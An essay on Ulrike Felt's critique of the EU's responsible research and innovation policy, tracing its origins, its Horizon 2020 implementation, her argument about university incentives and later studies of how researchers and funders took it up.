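# Ulrike Felt's critique of responsible research and innovation

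## How responsibility became a goal of EU research policy, 2007–2014

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is the EU policy idea that scientists, companies and citizens should align research and innovation with society's needs and values while the work is under way, not only judge the results afterwards. The European Commission took it up in 2011 and wrote it into Horizon 2020, the EU's 2014–2020 research funding programme. Ulrike Felt, a professor of science and technology studies (STS) at the University of Vienna, took part in the debates that preceded RRI and supports its aims but has also become one of its critics. STS examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

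Felt came to that field from physics. She took a doctorate in theoretical physics in Vienna in 1983, then spent about five years at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, on a team of historians studying the laboratory's origins. According to the University of Vienna's profile *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Ulrike Felt*, she has held her chair since 1999, was dean of social sciences from 2014 to 2018, and founded a research platform on RRI in academic practice in 2015. She had also advised the European Commission. *Professor Dr Ulrike Felt*, a profile from the Centre for Science and Policy in Cambridge, lists her as a member of the advisory group for the Commission's "Science and Society" programme from 2003 to 2006, a member of the European Research Advisory Board in 2006 and 2007, and rapporteur to an expert group on science and governance.

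### The 2007 expert report

That expert group first met in July 2005. The Commission's research directorate had asked it to analyse a "growing uneasiness" between science and society, which the long quarrel over genetically modified crops had made hard to ignore. Felt, Wynne and colleagues (2007), in *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously*, doubted this diagnosis and found no general mistrust of science in Europe. People distrusted particular fields but accepted, or even welcomed, much of the rest. Officials interpreted objections to a technology as fear of danger, but people often objected to its purposes, to the interests behind it, or to the inability of institutions to cope with effects that nobody had predicted. Regulators considered almost nothing except whether a product was safe, so they had little use for such objections. The group wanted public bodies to appraise the promised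 benefits of an innovation as well, and proposed renaming "risk governance" as "innovation governance".

Felt was a principal author of the text, but the arguments belong to the group. Her university describes her as the group's co-chair with Brian Wynne, a British STS scholar, while the title page lists Wynne as chairman and Felt as rapporteur, the member in charge of drafting. Wynne recounts in his preface that he and Felt produced the first full draft in the summer of 2006 from the members' working papers. Smaller teams then rewrote the chapters, sometimes radically, and each chapter went through at least three revisions. Every member except Isabelle Stengers signed up to the result, though Wynne warned that they did not all agree with every word. He also thanks René von Schomberg, a Commission official who joined them in September 2006 and five years later wrote the standard definition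 of RRI.

The group's main contribution to the later debate is a contrast between two "regimes" of innovation, or sets of rules and habits for how innovation gets done. They called one the economics of technoscientific promises. Its promoters announce that an emerging technology (biotechnology in the 1980s, nanotechnology in the 2000s) will solve problems of health or sustainability, and the announcement attracts money, people and political support before there is anything to test. They add urgency by warning that foreign competitors will leave no place for latecomers. The promoters do the work while citizens wait to become customers. Felt and colleagues noticed that promoters tend to tell investors and patent offices that a technology is brand new, while telling a worried public that it continues what people have always done.

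The group objected to this regime partly on practical grounds. Promises on that scale regularly fail, and disappointment follows the hype. Officials who have championed a promise also find it hard to act for the public once doubts arise, and debate narrows to whether people are for or against. Felt (2009), in an article with the same title as the report, said more bluntly that the regime too often focuses on short-term financial returns.

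The alternative was collective experimentation, in which people who share a concern try things out with researchers and work out their goals as they go. Examples include programmers who write open-source software, patients' associations that take part in health research, French farmers who breed plants with scientists, and public trials of electric vehicles. Felt and colleagues acknowledged that such work is slow and loosely coordinated, and that many people prefer to wait until others have taken the risk. A patients' association can also end up as a testing ground for a drug company. Collective experimentation also requires new rules on intellectual property, such as the open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on a program.

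The group also admitted that it had not treated the regimes evenly, because it thought a European knowledge society should in the long term rest on experimentation. It wrote that technological promises "should help, not lead", but that the contrast between the regimes was "not a complete dichotomy". However, it had little evidence for the regime it favoured. Most of its cases came from areas where users can tinker cheaply. It found only a few pockets of collective experimentation in agricultural biotechnology, and only good intentions in nanotechnology.

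### ELSA and the objections to it

The Commission already had a standard way of dealing with the social side of new technologies. ELSA, short for ethical, legal and social aspects, entered EU research funding in 1994, as Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014) recount in *Adapt or perish?* The approach had started with the Human Genome Project. A large programme in a field such as genomics would include a smaller project in which philosophers, lawyers or social scientists studied the implications. *Reflection as a Deliberative and Distributed Practice* reports that some commentators thought ELSA researchers dwelt too much on risks and downsides, while others thought they let the scientific programme determine which issues they studied.

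Felt's own objections are close to the latter complaint. In 2012 and 2013 she chaired a committee of seven STS scholars for the European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations, which produced *Science in Society* (2013). The committee wrote that ELSA projects too often ran separately from the scientific work and downstream of it, and so took too little account of the funding, institutions and daily practices that had shaped the science. Scientists could leave the reflection to a colleague from the humanities, who was supposed to handle the "ELSA aspects" but was not expected to ask whether the programme's goals were desirable. The committee warned of a "ritualisation trap", in which researchers delegate reflection, treat it as a procedure to follow, or confine it to a set moment near the end of a project.

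The committee also looked at an attempt to bring social scientists closer to the research. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation granted more than $23 million to a consortium in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, and charged two scholars, Rabinow and Bennett, with addressing ethics and safety from inside it. They were to work alongside the biologists from the start, as ELSA's critics had asked. The collaboration ended in a widely debated "divorce", and accounts of it describe disinterest, dismissal and sometimes hostility from the scientists. In Britain, Claire Marris and Nikolas Rose had a friendlier reception. The biologists they worked with talked openly about uncertainties in internal discussions, but those uncertainties were often missing when the field was presented to journalists or in official public dialogues. Both accounts concern a single field and come from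 the social scientists involved, so they are limited evidence, but they suggest that social scientists can work alongside researchers without gaining influence over the research.

Defending ELSA, Zwart and colleagues dispute that the interactive and forward-looking side of RRI was new. According to the editorial *ELSA and RRI*, Myskja and colleagues likewise argued that ELSA researchers had for years used the variety of approaches that people were now demanding, and that there was no need to reject their work in favour of something else.

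### A label and its definitions

The Commission used the term RRI before defining it. On 16 May 2011 it opened a two-day workshop on "responsible research and innovation" in Brussels. Few if any of the delegates had heard of RRI, and the director who welcomed them, Octavi Quintana Trias, asked them to help define it. In the view of Zwart and colleagues, ELSA was also a label introduced from above before the concept behind it was stable.

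The new label brought together many existing concerns. *Responsible research and innovation* mentions the old dilemma of control (by the time people know what a technology will do, it is hard to change), anxiety about the public value of science, and the question of how far citizens should help set research agendas. The label also had political backing. In April 2012 the research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, told a conference in Odense that research and innovation must respond to society's needs and reflect its values.

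*Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown?* quotes Von Schomberg's definition of RRI as "a transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other groups in society learn to respond to one another. They consider the ethical acceptability, sustainability and social desirability of the innovation process "and its marketable products", in order to embed scientific and technological advances properly in society. Under ELSA, a specialist studied the implications of somebody else's project, whereas Von Schomberg's definition makes everyone involved, including companies, answerable to one another. Von Schomberg also called for foresight and impact assessments that go beyond a technology's expected market benefits and risks.

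In 2013 the members of Felt's committee thought that RRI fit the 2007 call for innovation governance, but they found the notion "rather vaguely described" and speculated that its sponsors lacked the imagination to give it content. They also distinguished accountability from responsibility, which the word "responsible" can blur together. They used "accountability" to mean following binding procedures, such as filling in the forms for ethical clearance, and "responsibility" to mean a more personal engagement with values and with what society expects of research. They feared that too much accountability could narrow what researchers pay attention to.

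A more practical version came from Britain in the same year. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) divided the idea into four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They had developed the framework partly through work with a publicly funded project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Felt later used the framework in teaching. In her Barcelona lecture, *Universities and their role in fostering "response–ability"* (2019), she attached a question or prompt to each dimension. The spelling "response–ability" is her own and describes responsibility as an ability to respond to new challenges.

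For Felt, reflexivity means questioning one's activities, commitments and assumptions about the role of biobanks and their impact. A biobank is a store of tissue samples and associated data that researchers use for medical studies. One such assumption might be that a larger collection always means better medicine. Felt worded her other prompts for innovations in general, but they also apply to biobanks. Anticipation means thinking systematically about how an innovation will affect the way people live, so a biobank's founders might consider what a sample could one day reveal about a donor's relatives. Inclusion means asking who has a voice in the design, use and maintenance of an innovation, who has none, and who benefits. The founders might ask whether donors have any say in which studies use their samples. Responsiveness means designing and maintaining an innovation so that it can adapt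 to later needs and experiences. A biobank would need a way to change its rules if donors objected to a use that nobody had foreseen when they agreed to take part.

### The Horizon 2020 keys

When Horizon 2020 opened in 2014, RRI was one of its cross-cutting themes. Commission officials had broken it down into five "keys" (public engagement, gender equality, open access to results, science education and ethics) rather than the four dimensions. Some lists had a sixth key, governance, which the officials dropped because it seemed too hard to put into a work programme.

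The Commission chose these keys because they matched the headings under which it had been funding work on science and society before anyone there spoke of RRI, so the staff could carry on with what they knew. A 2013 options paper had set out four possible policies, from business as usual to a legally binding initiative. The Commission settled on the second, "improved business as usual".

The keys had advantages. An official can count open-access articles, a physicist can understand the purpose of a gender plan, and the inequality it addresses was real. But several of RRI's early advocates later concluded that the larger purpose had been lost. They had wanted scientists, companies and citizens to direct innovation together towards problems such as climate change and ageing populations, and to change the institutions that govern innovation. They were judging what others had made of their idea,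 so some disappointment was to be expected, but a comparison of the two lists supports them. Anticipation and responsiveness have no key, and only public engagement comes close to addressing what direction research should take, so a project could do well on all five keys without anyone asking whether it was worth doing.

This outcome fits an earlier account by Felt's committee, in which EU policy on science and society builds up in layers, like sediment. The lowest layer, from 1989, consists of information campaigns and opinion surveys. Above it are efforts to raise awareness of science, then dialogue and participation, then "science in society", and finally RRI. A new layer never removes the older ones, and an old one can resurface under pressure. Science education, which became one of the keys, dates back to the lower layers.

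In 2000 the EU's governments adopted the Lisbon Agenda, which committed them to building the world's leading knowledge-based economy by 2010. In 2007 Felt and colleagues remarked that this commitment fit awkwardly with the EU's promise to involve the public and respect its doubts. The financial crisis then made the problem worse. RRI entered EU policy alongside the "Innovation Union", a plan based on the view that Europe's competitiveness, jobs and future standard of living depended on its ability to innovate. The European Science Foundation committee, whose members stressed that they were not against innovation, worried that officials would come to treat reflection as a luxury for better times. Policy makers asked how to foster science, and how fast, much more often than they asked why or who had decided.

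RRI's supporters answered that a technology poorly embedded in society will not succeed, so responsibility ultimately serves competitiveness. The fate of genetically modified crops in Europe gives this some support. But the argument helps little when the two goals conflict, for example when a public consultation would make a company lose its lead over a rival. Neither von Schomberg's definition nor the keys specify which goal should then take priority. In Barcelona, Felt described universities as being in the same position. They are expected to be "engines for economic growth" while standing up for academic values, and "highly competitive and efficient" while remaining open, explorative and cooperative.

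## Felt's argument of 2015–2018: why universities work against responsibility

Before the Barcelona lecture, Felt had explained why universities cope badly with such double expectations in a chapter of *Responsible Innovation 3*, edited by Asveld, van Dam-Mieras and colleagues (2017). Its title names two possible futures for RRI, "response-able practices" or "new bureaucracies of virtue". Felt asks how researchers could come to treat RRI as a core value when universities define excellence and relevance so narrowly. She warns that, as universities now run, researchers may treat RRI only as a formality.

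Felt drew on interviews with researchers and policy makers, focus groups, policy documents and observation from five research projects between 2004 and 2014. Most of this material came from Austria. The projects covered subjects such as nanotechnology, genome research and the public, and working lives in the life sciences, but none dealt explicitly with RRI. Felt therefore knew a good deal about how researchers describe their careers and duties, but less about what they do when a funder asks them for RRI. She acknowledges that the chapter is a forecast on that point.

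### Responsibility in the service of growth

Felt calls RRI a buzzword, a term that names something everyone approves of but leaves its content vague, so people who want different things can all support it. The Commission promised that RRI would bring excellent science, a competitive economy and social progress all at once, without compromising sustainability or ethics. Felt calls RRI "moral glue" because it holds together promises that might otherwise conflict. In 2009 the European Research Area Board, which advised the Commission, had also promised both socially beneficial action and freedom of thought. Felt remarks that the board did not explain how to achieve them together.

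One promise outweighed the others. In a 2018 handbook chapter on RRI, which Marris (2018) introduces in *Genomic technologies in the bioeconomy*, Felt writes that a steady flow of innovations for international competitiveness has become "the core mantra in European discourse". This restricts what people can ask in the name of responsibility. Researchers in a genomics programme, for instance, can easily discuss how to protect patients' data, but will find it much harder to ask whether the same money would do more good in ordinary clinics, because the programme exists to produce genomic innovations.

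According to Marris, who worked with British synthetic biologists, Felt thought RRI had missed an opportunity to help people challenge the ties between new technology and capitalism. To do so, its programmes would have had to make room for uncomfortable questions, such as whether scientific progress necessarily leads to healthier lives. Marris adds from her own experience that natural scientists usually led these programmes, which limited the roles social scientists could play. She concludes, crediting Felt with the suggestion, that RRI seems destined to serve neoliberal ideas by taking the politics out of the debate. However, "destined" is Marris's word, and Felt treats the outcome as open in the 2017 chapter.

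That chapter distinguishes the *value* of an innovation, mostly its market value, from the *values* in it, meaning whose concerns shaped it. Felt also draws on Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, who warned that calls for research to be "relevant" to users often entangle commerce with politics and hide both. Many of those who wanted RRI in universities hoped for research that would question its own agenda rather than serve one that nobody involved was allowed to question. Felt feared they would get research that was better defended against public criticism but still headed in the same direction.

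A defender of the Commission could reply that RRI would never have entered Horizon 2020 without the promise of competitiveness. This is plausible, and much of it is consistent with Felt's account of buzzwords, which attract many supporters because they are vague. But Felt is concerned with what RRI could do once it was in the programme. Von Schomberg, whose definition of RRI mentions marketable products, later came close to her view. In *Responsible innovation universities and public research institutes have to be radically adapted*, an interview from January 2020, he said RRI's biggest challenge was the need to compensate for global, market-driven innovation. He gave the example of AI, which he expected to be shaped more by competition among companies such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba than by any poorly funded initiative for "good" AI.

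### What universities reward

The pressure to compete reaches individual researchers through new public management, the practice of running public bodies by competition, targets and measured performance. Universities compare people and departments by their output, and Felt observes that they increasingly value only activities that can be counted. Researchers learn the criteria and adapt to them, sometimes by gaming them, until they are in effect auditing themselves. They can resist, but this takes effort and involves risks that a professor can bear more easily than a postdoc.

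Most research money now comes as short external grants. Felt calls this "projectification", and it has brought the language of work packages, deliverables and person-months into academic life. It has also made short contracts typical for younger researchers, who need publications from each project to get the next one.

Over the same two decades, funders and universities also gave researchers a growing list of duties towards society, many of them now labelled RRI. Universities may praise this work as "academic citizenship", but they tend to see it as service outside the core job and value it less. Felt cites research showing that women often do more than their share of this work.

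Felt's material suggests that researchers who resent being measured may also object to RRI, though she found this objection weaker than the one to performance targets. These researchers often spoke of a better past, in which they chose their own topics and spent less time selling their results. In these stories, science flourished because it kept a reasonable distance from society, and the benefits followed by themselves in the long run. Abolishing the metrics would therefore free some time, but it would not by itself lead researchers to spend that time on society's concerns.

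Felt treats all these accounts as parts of a "narrative infrastructure", the shared stock of stories through which researchers explain what good research is and what they owe society. Researchers use these stories, which no single person writes, to judge what they can risk doing. The approach is limited because people do not always act as they talk. But it shows that a funder who introduces RRI adds one more story to several that already conflict.

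### An imaginary applicant

A hypothetical plant biologist has eighteen months left on her contract. To stay in research, she needs two good papers and a grant of her own. The grant application includes a section on RRI, and she is not sure what the funder wants. This would have been a common problem in the last years of Horizon 2020, when, according to *Governing beyond the project*, individual programmes had to work out RRI in their own terms with little guidance.

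She does have a real question about her work, which is whether the drought-resistant wheat she wants to develop might suit large farms but be of little use to the small ones nearby. To find out, she would have to spend months talking to farmers, and she might then have to choose a different trait. Those months would not produce a paper, and reviewers like a plan with firm deliverables. So she adapts a page from a colleague's successful application, adds a sociologist to the budget and schedules a workshop with farmers for month 33 of the 36-month project.

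She wins the grant. At the workshop the farmers tell her they would have preferred a variety that keeps its yield in poor soil. By then it is too late to change anything, and she is busy applying for her next job. The final report lists the workshop as a completed deliverable, and the funder records that the project met its RRI requirement.

The biologist fell into the "ritualisation trap" that Felt's committee had described in 2013, even though nobody in this story cheated and she cared about the farmers from the start. The 2017 chapter also explains why sensible people fall into it.

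### Accountable or response-able

In 2017 Felt used the spellings "account-able" and "response-able" to mark her committee's distinction between accountability and responsibility. An account-able researcher can show a funder that she did what they had agreed. A response-able researcher is willing and able to answer the complex questions that arise between science and society, with attention to the values involved. Many of these questions come up unplanned. The biologist, for example, could not respond to what the farmers said at her workshop, though she could account for the workshop itself.

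The committee had stressed personal engagement, but Felt now puts more weight on what she calls "responsibility conditions", the circumstances that make it easier or harder for researchers to act on their concerns. Researchers who care a great deal may still be unable to respond, and an ethics course will not help them if their contracts are about to end.

Taxpayers are entitled to know what happened to their money, and an ethics form can stop a bad experiment, but Felt worries about what happens when reflection has to fit on a form. Managers like forms because they provide tangible evidence that somebody has considered society's values, and because managers can use them to standardise and control what counts as having done so. She gives the example of medical consent forms, which critics often say serve the medical establishment better than they help patients make an informed choice. Felt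 also applied the phrase "new bureaucracies of virtue" to RRI that exists mainly as paperwork. Marie-Andrée Jacob and Annelise Riles had coined it in 2007 when they studied informed consent.

In the chapter, Felt expected RRI to conflict with new public management, which she called a powerful opponent of RRI's values. If the two simply stand side by side, "without a clear idea of how time and space can be made" for reflection, she thought RRI risks turning into forms and rituals. But she also stressed that researchers find personal arrangements between competing demands, and that these demands do not determine what they do. Some later authors cite the chapter for a stronger claim, that RRI and new public management cannot coexist at the level of the whole system.

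Felt's claim implies that universities could begin by protecting some time for reflection and rewarding people who use it well. If new public management and RRI could not coexist, universities would have to dismantle new public management before RRI could achieve anything, but Felt does not go that far. Her evidence could not have shown that the two are incompatible, because it came from projects that were not about RRI.

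### Why marketable is not the same as valuable

A year later Felt took the argument to university leaders. In *How to weave societal responsibility into the fabric of universities* (2018), she, Fochler and colleagues complained that universities had been strangely silent in a debate led mostly by funders and policy makers. The University of Vienna lists a shorter version in *Times Higher Education* on 6 September 2018. Two of the five authors, the biochemist Renée Schroeder and the ecosystem scientist Andreas Richter, work in the life sciences, so the criticism did not come only from social scientists.

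The essay criticises the habit of looking for a university's public value "downstream", in products, start-ups and skilled graduates who contribute to growth. This leaves responsibility to whoever later uses or sells the knowledge, so nobody has to think about it while planning the research. The habit also rests on a mistaken view of how knowledge becomes useful. Felt and colleagues point to studies of innovation in which the benefits arrived indirectly and unforeseeably. Finally, looking downstream misses researchers who want to benefit society but have no product, such as a soil scientist who has nothing to patent but may hope that her measurements will one day help a government respond to climate change.

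The authors object to defining a need by whether something sells, because people without money to spend, and people not yet born, then have no influence on what researchers study. They are not against products, since a vaccine that no company makes will not protect anyone, and a sale can be a sign that research has met a need.

### Conflicting schedules

Researchers' lack of time is a recurring theme in both texts, and it involves more than long working hours. Projects turn research time into something that people buy and sell, which raises the question, as Felt puts it, of who owns whose time and who can decide how to spend it. A researcher typically has a grant that ends on one date, a contract that ends on another, and an evaluation that may cover a different period. Young researchers have to build a coherent life out of these separate periods. In the 2018 essay, Felt and colleagues argue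 that such partly contradictory schedules often leave people no time for societal questions, even if they are sensitive to them.

A few extra hours a week would not solve this, because the biologist's question about small farms might take a season or several years to answer, which does not fit any of her calendars. Project planning also encourages researchers to assume that time runs along one path towards a goal. Felt calls this habit "trajectorism", a word she borrows from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai. Applicants have to set out such a path in advance and name possible applications earlier than researchers once did. This is hard to reconcile with anticipation, which requires people to keep several futures in mind, including some in which the project turns out to have been a mistake, because an applicant who wrote at length about those would probably not get the grant.

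Felt's work on academic time later went beyond the debate about RRI. *The Temporal Fabric of Academic Lives: Of Weaving, Repairing, and Resisting* (Felt, 2021) concludes Filip Vostal's collection *Inquiring into Academic Timescapes*. The publication list *Ulrike Felt* also includes a 2022 chapter on time, funding and assessment in research across disciplines, and a 2025 book, *Academic Times: Contesting the Chronopolitics of Research*. "Chronopolitics" means the politics of time, or how power works through deadlines and schedules. Both subtitles present the organisation of time as something people can oppose, which fits with what Felt insisted in 2017, that researchers do not simply submit to the system around them.

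### The remedies of 2018

Felt and colleagues want universities to begin with teaching. Students learn highly specialised skills but get little practice in thinking about what their field means for society. They cite a study suggesting that young life scientists even unlearn this kind of reflection, and return to it only when they lead their own group. Felt and colleagues would teach it as part of good scientific practice. They want the scientists in each field to work out the details, because a standard module would soon become another chore.

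They also want universities to change how they hire professors. A committee would consider how well candidates can reflect on their research in its social context, and whether they can pass this ability on to students. Professors stay for a long time and train many others, so each appointment has lasting effects. Finally, they want universities to accept that quality means different things in different fields and to try out forms of evaluation that go beyond the usual indicators, though they firmly reject a standard metric for responsibility.

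These proposals assume that universities have a duty, besides research and teaching, to look after the body of knowledge that society may need later. This body of knowledge is called a "knowledge ecology" because, like an ecosystem, it depends on diversity. Some knowledge answers urgent questions, and some may matter only for problems that nobody can yet foresee. A university that kept only the fields with the best current figures would leave society less prepared for such problems.

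The authors would have people judge responsibility case by case and make that judgement matter in appointments. The obvious objection is that universities ignore what they do not measure. Felt's own diagnosis strengthens this objection, because if only countable activities count, responsibility seems likely to lose out when it is not counted. The authors answer that another metric would invite box-ticking, and that societal concerns vary too much between fields for a common scale.

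This is a convincing argument against a metric. The biologist would have scored full marks on a count of workshops with farmers. The proposal would still reward responsibility, since a professorship is about the largest reward a university can offer. But judgement can become a ritual too. Once candidates know that the committee will ask about society, they will prepare a polished statement, and busy committee members who owe their own positions to the old criteria may not be able to tell whether it reflects a real sense of responsibility.

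The reward also comes late, because the biologist would have to survive for perhaps ten years on papers and grants before any such committee saw her application. The authors describe excellence and responsibility as supporting each other. That may be true of a university over decades, but she has eighteen months, and an afternoon spent with farmers leaves her less time to write a paper. They ask universities to provide "time and space" for societal issues but don't specify how much, or who would pay for it. Universities could not settle this alone, because funders set the terms of most projects. Von Schomberg made a similar point in 2020 when he called for institutional change in public policy and innovation management as well as in universities. Rejecting the metric would be easier to defend if funders gave researchers like her immediate help, such as a few paid months at the start of a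 grant to talk to farmers and change the plan.

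## What studies of researchers and projects found, 2018–2024

After Felt's 2017 forecast, her own group asked researchers about RRI directly, and others examined what happened when funders in Brussels, Britain and Norway wrote it into their programmes. They mostly found, as Felt had expected, that RRI appeared far more often in documents than in research. They agree less on the cause. Felt points to what universities reward, but RRI may also have struggled because few people knew what it meant, or because funders did not insist on it.

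### A card game about responsibility

Life scientists are not used to discussing their responsibilities to society, so asking them directly may not work well. Felt and two colleagues therefore adapted a card game her group had developed to help citizens discuss nanotechnology. The new version, IMAGINE RRI (2018), takes about three hours and works best with five to eight players, who can be anyone from doctoral students to group leaders.

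In the first round, each player reads 12 cards that describe what a responsible researcher is or does, then picks the one they most agree with and the one they most disagree with. Some cards contradict RRI's main ideas. The second round has 15 cards with cartoons of laboratory life and questions about them, for example about handling images honestly. Players choose the two that matter most in their own work. The last round has 13 cards with remarks in a researcher's voice, some real and some invented, about conditions such as metrics and temporary contracts. Players again choose two.

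In each round, players take about ten minutes to read and choose cards, each explains their choice, and the facilitator asks which choices surprised the others. Anyone who finds no suitable card can write one. The facilitator keeps time and avoids acting as the expert on RRI. Felt and her colleagues found that when players had a card to back their opinion, they took criticism less personally, and junior researchers found it easier to speak up in front of their bosses.

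One group argued about temporary contracts. A player said that researchers should not cheat even if their four years were ending without a clear result. A group leader replied that deadlines make people responsible, and recalled that some scientists who got permanent jobs early in life "then basically stopped working". Another player wanted flexible deadlines for when experiments went wrong. The group leader's view conflicts with Felt's view that short contracts are an obstacle to responsibility, though the group leader was talking about responsibility for getting work done rather than for its effects on society.

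The game takes far less time than placing a social scientist in a laboratory for months, but it is less thorough. Felt and her colleagues did not test whether players later changed anything in their research, and expected the effect to be limited and uncertain.

### What life scientists accepted and what they passed on

The group also used the cards to study how researchers think. Between 2016 and 2018 it held 11 discussions with 97 people in total and conducted 28 interviews, 15 of them with group leaders who had not used the cards. In total, 112 researchers from six institutions in Vienna took part. The results appeared in 2020.

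The participants most readily accepted a responsibility to be diligent, meaning to do careful experiments and report them honestly. They could describe how they practised it, for example by going through raw data together in lab meetings. Communicating with the public came second. Most saw it as a task for science as a whole and optional for any one scientist. They usually took it to mean teaching people about subjects such as vaccines, and few could give examples beyond a school talk or a newspaper interview.

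The researchers disagreed most about whether society's concerns should influence what they study. Most considered this a private matter. One group leader was personally motivated by global food security but added that "it's not for everybody". Another found it easy to justify cancer research to funders, but was really interested in the mechanism.

Most participants assigned responsibility for applications and their consequences to other people, at a later date. This fits what historians call the linear model, in which scientists produce knowledge undisturbed and others turn it into benefits afterwards. A master's student, citing nuclear bombs, objected that you "cannot just wash your hands", but this was a minority view. Participants also blamed "the system" for leaving them no time, without naming anyone in a university or funding body who could change it. "I am paid for publishing," said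 one group leader, who called the implications of research a luxury.

The group explains this pattern by the stories in the researchers' narrative infrastructure. Its web page, the University of Vienna's *Narratives*, describes the aim as understanding how life scientists "address and silence responsibility" when they talk about their work. The story about diligence describes things they do every week, and under the linear model, careful work will eventually benefit everyone. A researcher who believes both can think she has done her duty to society once she publishes, so she can approve of RRI and see no reason to change her project. Universities reinforce the story when they reward publications and grants, which belong to the production end of the linear model.

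The study supports Felt, with some reservations. The last deck of cards invited complaints about metrics and contracts, so it is unsurprising that people made them. New public management cannot have created the linear model, which goes back at least to 1945, when the American science administrator Vannevar Bush promoted it. The study also covered only one field and one city, and it recorded what people said, not what they did.

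Two smaller findings bear on the remedies proposed in 2018. Students were more open to society's concerns than senior researchers. This may be because training makes people unlearn such interests, but the data came from a single point in time, so the difference could also be generational. Researchers at an institute whose leaders considered social responsibility in hiring were also more open than those at a university institute, which gives some support to the proposal to change appointments. However, the group warned that these were only differences of degree, and people who already cared may have chosen that institute.

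### Citizens and a health data platform

Felt's group also tried to practise RRI from inside a large project, Smart4Health, which Horizon 2020 funded and which aimed to build a prototype platform for Europeans' health data. In their framework for the project, Felt and colleagues adopted the four dimensions of the 2013 British framework as guiding principles. The design relied on "co-creation", in which future users help develop the product, and Smart4Health's *Report on the methodological design of the co-creation environment* promised to put citizens "centre stage". As Felt and colleagues described the plan, citizens would take a more active part in their own health, which might relieve the health system, and could choose to give their data to research.

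In *Doing co-creation*, Felt, Öchsner and colleagues (2023) asked how much power and room for criticism co-creation gave participants. They analysed the EU funding calls that had framed their project, then reflected on their experience in it and on how citizens expressed criticism. They wanted co-creation to let people question the assumptions behind the work, including those of the social scientists.

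The funding calls matter because they are issued before any citizen is involved. A patient could object to a rule about who sees her records, but she could hardly redirect the money, because the partners had already committed to building a platform. More time for discussion would not remove that limit. The authors had helped run the process they were judging, which gave them close access but made it harder to stay detached. A single project also cannot show how common the problem is.

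### RRI across Horizon 2020

The broadest evaluation came from outside Felt's group. Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020), in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values*, traced RRI from the Commission's policy papers to individual projects. They read documents from all 19 parts of Horizon 2020, interviewed 257 people, and searched the stated objectives of 13,644 projects for words associated with the Commission's RRI keys.

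Novitzky and colleagues found RRI in the general strategy, less of it in the calls for proposals, and very little in the criteria that evaluators used to choose projects. Applicants therefore had no consistent reason to take it seriously. The vast majority of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 funding did not know the concept, according to a survey they cite. Novitzky and colleagues blame the way the Commission carried out the policy but defend its aim. Their word search cannot distinguish a sincere plan from a copied paragraph, and it may miss researchers who act responsibly without using the vocabulary.

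Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, looked more closely at eight of the 19 parts, using policy documents and 112 interviews (the match with the Vienna figure is coincidental). Their study is not a fully independent confirmation, because both teams worked in NewHoRRIzon, an EU project to assess and advance RRI, they shared several members, and their interviews probably overlap.

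The European Research Council, which had €13 billion for research chosen on scientific excellence alone, did not use the term RRI in its programme documents. Some interviewees saw RRI as a threat to scientific freedom, and one complained that it took up space in the application. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which supports researchers' training and mobility, evaluators were instructed not to consider ethical issues because a separate board dealt with them. When people in security research spoke of engaging "citizens", they meant practitioners, public authorities and industry.

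The programme for food and farming did best. Its evaluation criteria included RRI, and its projects often brought in farmers, companies and other groups. Tabarés and colleagues attribute much of this to habits that existed independently of the Commission's policy. Even here, when someone tried to introduce RRI into a project, colleagues reacted as if accused of having been irresponsible until then.

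Some of this evidence fits Felt's account of projectification. Projects usually lasted three to five years, which Tabarés and colleagues consider too short to change an organisation's routines. One person in the food programme said that partners might need a year or more just to find a common language. But the defenders of the European Research Council appealed to the freedom of science rather than a lack of time, and Tabarés and colleagues found that such cultural barriers were the most common and persistent. Money was also short, with the programme line for science and society receiving €462 million, about 0.6% of Horizon 2020's budget of nearly €80 billion.

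### Two funders that asked for it

In *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020) studied Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which adopted the four-dimension framework in 2013 under the name "responsible innovation". They interviewed 11 of its staff and 13 academics and analysed 299 funding calls. Two of the four authors had helped develop the framework, so they had no obvious motive to make the results look poor.

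Responsible innovation had committed supporters within the EPSRC, and the share of calls that mentioned it rose from 5% in 2013 to about a third from 2015. However, most of these mentions were a standard paragraph pointing to the framework, and only two calls in five years linked it to the evaluation of proposals. Universities responded weakly, and no more than 1.5% of applications mentioned responsible innovation in any year. Of the 115 EPSRC-funded doctoral training centres, four (3.5%) reported specific training in the framework, although 91% offered something related to ethics. The 3.5% figure may be an underestimate, because each centre had only 100 words to describe its work.

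Owen and colleagues' interviewees gave reasons much like Felt's. They said that universities did not reward this work and that it could harm young researchers by taking time from activities that counted towards a career. But they also mentioned confusion about the term, scientists' attachment to their autonomy, and a government that wanted research to produce growth.

Britain's national research assessment complicates the case against measurement. In 2014 it began to judge universities on the economic and social impact of their work. Owen and colleagues think this helped responsible innovation because researchers had to discuss what their work was for. They want future assessments to examine whether researchers have practised anticipation and reflection, and what difference it made. Such an assessment would come close to the standard metric that Felt and her co-authors rejected in 2018, though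 it could rely on judgement rather than a score.

In 2018 the EPSRC tightened its requirements. All students in its next round of doctoral centres had to receive training in responsible innovation, and the centres had to show that they had set aside resources for it. Owen and colleagues finished their research too early to see the effect.

Norway had made a similar demand earlier. From 2014, its research council required applicants in fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology to explain how they would follow the four dimensions. In *Experiments in interdisciplinarity* (2018), the social scientists Delgado and Åm recall that many senior scientists first encountered RRI through this requirement and came looking for someone who "does RRI" shortly before the deadline.

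One study drew on 37 interviews with Norwegian scientists, most of them full professors. Some had tried to follow the rules, and a few came to find them useful. A researcher in nanomedicine called a social scientist's questionnaire "a wake-up call". Others said that RRI did not apply to them, for example because cancer research was responsible in itself. The most common response was to write the required paragraph and carry on as before, which one scientist described as "mostly playing to the gallery". In a national biotechnology centre, some projects that had promised RRI activities postponed them towards the end or did not follow up on all of them.

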